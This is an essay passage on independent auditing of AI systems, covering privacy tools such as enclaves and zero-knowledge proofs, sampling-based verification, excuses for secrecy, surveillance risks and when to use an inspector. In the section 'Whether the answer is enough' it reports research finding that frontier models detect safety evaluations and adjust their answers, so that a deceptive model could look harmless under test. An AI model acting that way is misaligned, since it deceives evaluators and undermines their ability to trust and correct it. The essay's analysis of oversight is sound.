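Most outside evaluations are voluntary. Bucknall and colleagues point out that a developer who dislikes an evaluator's terms can refuse the evaluation without consequences, so evaluators have little bargaining power and often get only minimal access. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on tests run by the companies themselves or by assessors they select.

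Under these conditions, an agreed question may just be the one the developer was willing to answer. For example, a developer might know that its model reliably refuses dangerous requests in English but not in Swahili. It could offer the auditor an English test, run it honestly in an enclave and publish the result. The enclave's signed statement would not reveal that the developer had turned down a Swahili test.

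A law could take the choice away from developers, but lawmakers can also choose badly. According to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), New York City's 2021 law requiring audits of AI hiring tools appears to have been too narrow to change what employers do. Bucknall and colleagues also warn that a badly written requirement could reverse the imbalance and force developers to risk their models' security.

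The parties can agree most easily on routine tests written by someone other than the developer. They cannot agree in advance on questions that nobody has thought of yet, so investigations of unexpected behaviour need a different kind of access.

### When the answer is the secret

Privacy tools are good at revealing an answer without revealing the information around it. For example, an auditor can learn how often a model fails without receiving its weights. But the tools cannot help when the developer wants to hide the answer itself.

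Suppose a novelist wants to know whether a developer trained its model on her book. A program in an enclave could search the training data and release only a yes or a no. This would protect every other document, but the developer may care most about keeping that one answer secret, because a yes could lose it a lawsuit. Better cryptography cannot resolve this conflict, because the novelist wants the same fact that the developer wants to withhold, so somebody has to decide whether she is entitled to it.

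These technologies therefore end the trade-off when the developer objects to side effects of oversight, such as the theft of its weights, and the parties limit how much detail the results contain.

### What verification costs

Enclaves slow a well-configured test by only a few percent, so the added computing time is a minor concern for parties who trust the chip maker. Zero-knowledge proofs remove the need for that trust but take far more computing.

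Proving every reply would take too much computing for any popular service, but a service could prove a sample. At FlashProve's average overhead of 72 times, proving one reply in 1,000 would add about 7% to the provider's computing. A service with a million replies a day would produce 1,000 proofs a day. If it secretly used a cheaper model for 1% of replies, the chance that a day's sample would miss all of them is about one in 23,000. The provider would have to commit to every reply before learning which ones to prove, and it would have to serve a version of the model that the proof system supports.

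Sampling of this kind could address a problem Anthropic describes, in which a routing service between the customer and the developer quietly substitutes another model to save money. It would not help with a model the company never declared, and proofs of long agent tasks or of a large model's training still require far too much computation.

Audits also take people's time. Desai warns that smaller developers will not take part if assurance costs too much, which would leave gaps in oversight. A large company taking a fixed test can bear the cost today, but a start-up with ten employees and no lawyer may not be able to.

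### Whether the answer is enough

A correct score can still be misleading if the model detected that it was being tested. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a model capable of both deception and recognising tests could appear harmless during an evaluation and behave differently afterwards. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) cites evidence that frontier models detect safety evaluations with nearly 80% accuracy and adjust their answers. Apollo Research concludes that evaluators need deeper access, including to models' internals. Deeper access means moving to the right on the graph, giving up some secrecy to find faults that queries miss.

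Other decisions need an explanation as well as a number. Zaccour and colleagues mention a UK Home Office visa system that was biased against applicants of certain nationalities. Verified totals could show a gap between nationalities. To correct it, officials would need to know whether the training data, a written rule or something else caused it, and a rejected applicant would need to know what the system did in her own case.

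Someone must also have the power to act on what oversight reveals, because a failed test changes little if the developer can release the model anyway. The California report observes that transparency alone guarantees neither accountability nor compensation for people harmed by an AI system.

All four premises can hold for a standard test written by an outside body, with a small result and a consequence fixed in advance. The trade-off then nearly disappears. In most investigations, at least one premise fails and only the weaker claim holds.

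### Privacy as an excuse

Some secrets protect people, while others only protect an organisation from criticism. Zaccour and colleagues argue that privacy should not be an excuse for withholding the data that auditors need. They found that auditors with incomplete data are more likely to underestimate unfair differences between groups, so a company that gives auditors too little data may look fairer than it is.

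*Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) explains why outsiders should not take claims of secrecy at face value. A principal-agent problem arises when someone who acts on another's behalf can pursue their own interests instead. The paper treats organisations that make important decisions about people as agents of the public, and secrecy makes it harder for the public to notice when these organisations serve themselves.

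Organisations often say that people would game a system if they knew how it worked. Cofone and Strandburg accept this only when four conditions hold: the system relies on imperfect stand-ins for what it is trying to measure, the disclosure concerns something people can change, changing it is worth the effort, and the change improves their result without making them more deserving. A borrower who pays off debts after learning how a lender scores applicants has not gamed the system, because the borrower is now a better risk.

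The other common reason is trade secrecy, which is supposed to encourage innovation by stopping competitors from copying what a company has invested in. This reason is weak when a government builds its own system or has already paid a contractor to develop one. Trade secrecy law normally allows competitors to take a product apart to learn how it was made. They can rarely do this with an algorithm that a company runs in private, so the secret may last much longer than the law's designers expected.

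New York City officials have cited both trade secrecy and the risk of gaming to justify keeping parts of the school admissions lottery secret from families. Parents cannot change a random number, although knowing it might influence which schools they apply to. That could justify telling families their numbers later, but it is a poor reason to hide how the lottery works.

The trials at LinkedIn and Dailymotion weakened one excuse for secrecy, that a company cannot answer questions without handing over its data. But the same tools also give companies a new argument against letting investigators see the data. Trask and colleagues predicted that service providers would find it harder to justify demanding a copy of people's data once they could compute on it without seeing it. A developer could similarly argue that an auditor who asks to read transcripts should send a program instead. The auditor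 may have a good answer, since a program finds only what its author thought to look for, but a judge or minister may not know about that limitation.

### Exact proofs of weak tests

Suppose a developer advertises a certificate stating that its model gave no dangerous answers to 100 test requests, with a zero-knowledge proof attached. The chance that the proof is false might be one in $10^{31}$. Yet a model that gives dangerous help 1% of the time would have a 37% chance of passing the same test:

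$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37.$$

Customers who read that the result has been mathematically proved may think the first number describes the model's safety, when the second matters far more to them. Desai warns of a similar mistake with ordinary audits, where customers take narrow findings as a general endorsement. The Center for Democracy and Technology adds that a badly designed outside assessment system could protect AI companies more than people.

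Better labels would make the weaknesses of a test easier to notice, though they would not make the test stronger. Desai wants reports to state who did the work, which safeguards they examined and what they left out. A certificate could also give an expiry date and the highest failure rate consistent with the result, which is about 3% if a test of 100 requests finds no failures. A new service from the accountants' body AICPA and the AI certifier AIUC includes quarterly tests of AI agents.

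A harder objection is that the public cannot inspect the evidence. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged President Trump to publish the government's framework for reviewing frontier models and to develop it openly. If citizens can see neither the evidence nor the standard, they have to trust the reviewers completely.

Bucknall and colleagues call the case for public scrutiny compelling, but reply that it doesn't require disclosing every test. An official body could accredit evaluators, and evaluators could publish more about ordinary tests than about those involving national security. Similarly, learner drivers know which skills the examiner will check and how many mistakes are too many, but not the exact route. An AI auditor who fears that developers will aim for a particular measure can publish it after the test. Accreditation alone would be a weaker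 solution, because the public would have to trust one more institution.

### Compared with no access

Critics often compare a restricted audit with a full investigation that nobody has offered. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators often get limited access and information, and little time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what this means in practice. Zaccour and colleagues find that few organisations outside the frontier companies give independent researchers any access, so auditors use public data or try to rebuild the algorithm themselves.

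Even a narrow double-blind test is valuable because an auditor who would otherwise have only a press release can learn one reliable fact. The auditor can also publish a list of the questions the developer refused.

The argument is much weaker when a government is deciding what to require. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* points out that some secrecy is a policy choice that ordinary disclosure or audit-access laws can reverse. Financial auditors already have legal rights to information that AI auditors lack. A legislature should therefore compare an enclave test with the access it could demand rather than the access companies offer.

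Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) notes that key AI companies have committed to letting outside evaluators into their operations, and asks how to make the results useful. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questions whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight. If such commitments last, it will be harder to defend a narrow test as better than nothing.

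### Efficient surveillance

A government can use the same technologies to find its critics. Suppose ten million citizens each send 50 messages a day. If one officer can read 2,000 messages a day, reading all of them would take 250,000 officers. A program could instead search every message for banned slogans and report only the names of the people who used them.

Such a system could satisfy all five parts of the framework. No official would read the innocent messages, and the reports would contain only names. Digital signatures would confirm who sent each message, and a proof would show that the search ran correctly. Several ministries could share control of the program. The government could even hide the list of slogans from citizens, using the methods that hide an auditor's questions from a developer. The system would protect privacy better than officers reading letters, but it would also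 be a more effective tool of repression.

Trask and colleagues saw this danger. In their example, a company learns from people's online activity under perfect encryption and differential privacy, then uses what it learns to manipulate them. They call the tools "morally agnostic". They also remark in passing that people arguably should not solve the copy problem completely. One reason to agree is that a system that prevented every unauthorised copy would also stop an employee from giving a journalist evidence of a crime.

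Drexler is more hopeful. *Security without Dystopia* describes a system for detecting plans for bombings or biological attacks without exposing everyone's private lives. AI systems would search detailed data inside a sealed environment but could report only specific signs of a threat. Human investigators could ask a limited number of questions about particular cases, and strong evidence would give them access to more information, much as a subpoena does.

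Suppose 100 of the ten million citizens are planning attacks, and the AI detects 90% of them while wrongly flagging 0.1% of everyone else. It would report 90 plotters and about 10,000 innocent people. If investigators could open only 500 of these cases, chosen at random, they would find four or five plotters. If they opened every case, they would find all 90 but expose the private lives of about 10,000 innocent people. That is far fewer than ten million, which supports Drexler's case, but investigators would still have to expose more innocent people to find more plotters.

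The cap of 500 is also only a setting, so if one government holds all the keys, it can raise the cap to ten million or change the target from bombs to slogans. To prevent this, Drexler proposes dividing permissions among several parties and making the overseers subject to oversight themselves. This works in countries where courts or other bodies can refuse the government, which are also the countries where abuse is least likely.

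Drexler's case is stronger between rival states, because neither can change the rules alone. He cites the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union allowed inspections of missile sites and left their silos visible to satellites. Each side revealed enough to show it was following an agreement while keeping other military secrets. Drexler describes what the tools could do under good rules. This is consistent with the warning in the 2020 paper by Trask's team that the tools will enforce bad rules just as well.

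### When to publish and when to send an inspector

Privacy tools are unnecessary for much of what oversight requires. Four questions help to decide when they are worth the trouble:

1. Would publication harm anyone, apart from embarrassing the organisation?
2. Can somebody write the question down before seeing the evidence?
3. Would a leak cause damage that nobody could undo?
4. Is there an inspector whom both sides trust?

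If publication would do no serious harm, the organisation should publish. If nobody can write the question in advance, a person usually has to look at the material. Bucknall and colleagues suggest a neutral intermediary who can see the whole evaluation and tell each side what it needs to know. This requires no new technology, but developers would have to give up some control, and the recursive oversight problem would return. Privacy tools make most sense when the question is clear, a leak could not be undone and the parties cannot agree on a person to trust.

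| Information | Suitable method | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| What a safety test covers and what counts as a pass | Publication, after the test if necessary | The public needs it to judge the result |
| Error rates for different groups of people | Publication | They give little help to rivals or cheats |
| A secret model's score on secret questions | Privacy tools | The question is fixed, and a leak of either secret would be permanent |
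| How often customers' conversations contain a known type of harm | Privacy tools | Reading them would expose people whom nobody suspects |
| Why an AI agent attacked a real company | An inspector, then a public summary | Each discovery raises new questions |
| Whether managers ignored a warning | An inspector with legal powers | The evidence is in documents and people's memories |

Organisations can also combine these methods. Cofone and Strandburg propose starting with error rates, which an organisation can publish without revealing trade secrets or helping anyone cheat. Suppose a lender wrongly rejects 20% of reliable borrowers in one district and 5% in another. Under their proposal, this gap would create a presumption in favour of further disclosure, even though it does not prove discrimination. The lender would have to justify the gap or reveal more about its system, if necessary only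 to a restricted audience.

This approach was developed for systems that make decisions about people, and it needs some adjustment for frontier models. Publishing details of a new model's architecture could save a rival months of work, even if similar details about a lender's system may be harmless. But the burden of proof can work the same way for both. A developer that wants to keep something secret should have to say whom publication would harm, how, and for how long, and an outsider should be able to challenge the answer.
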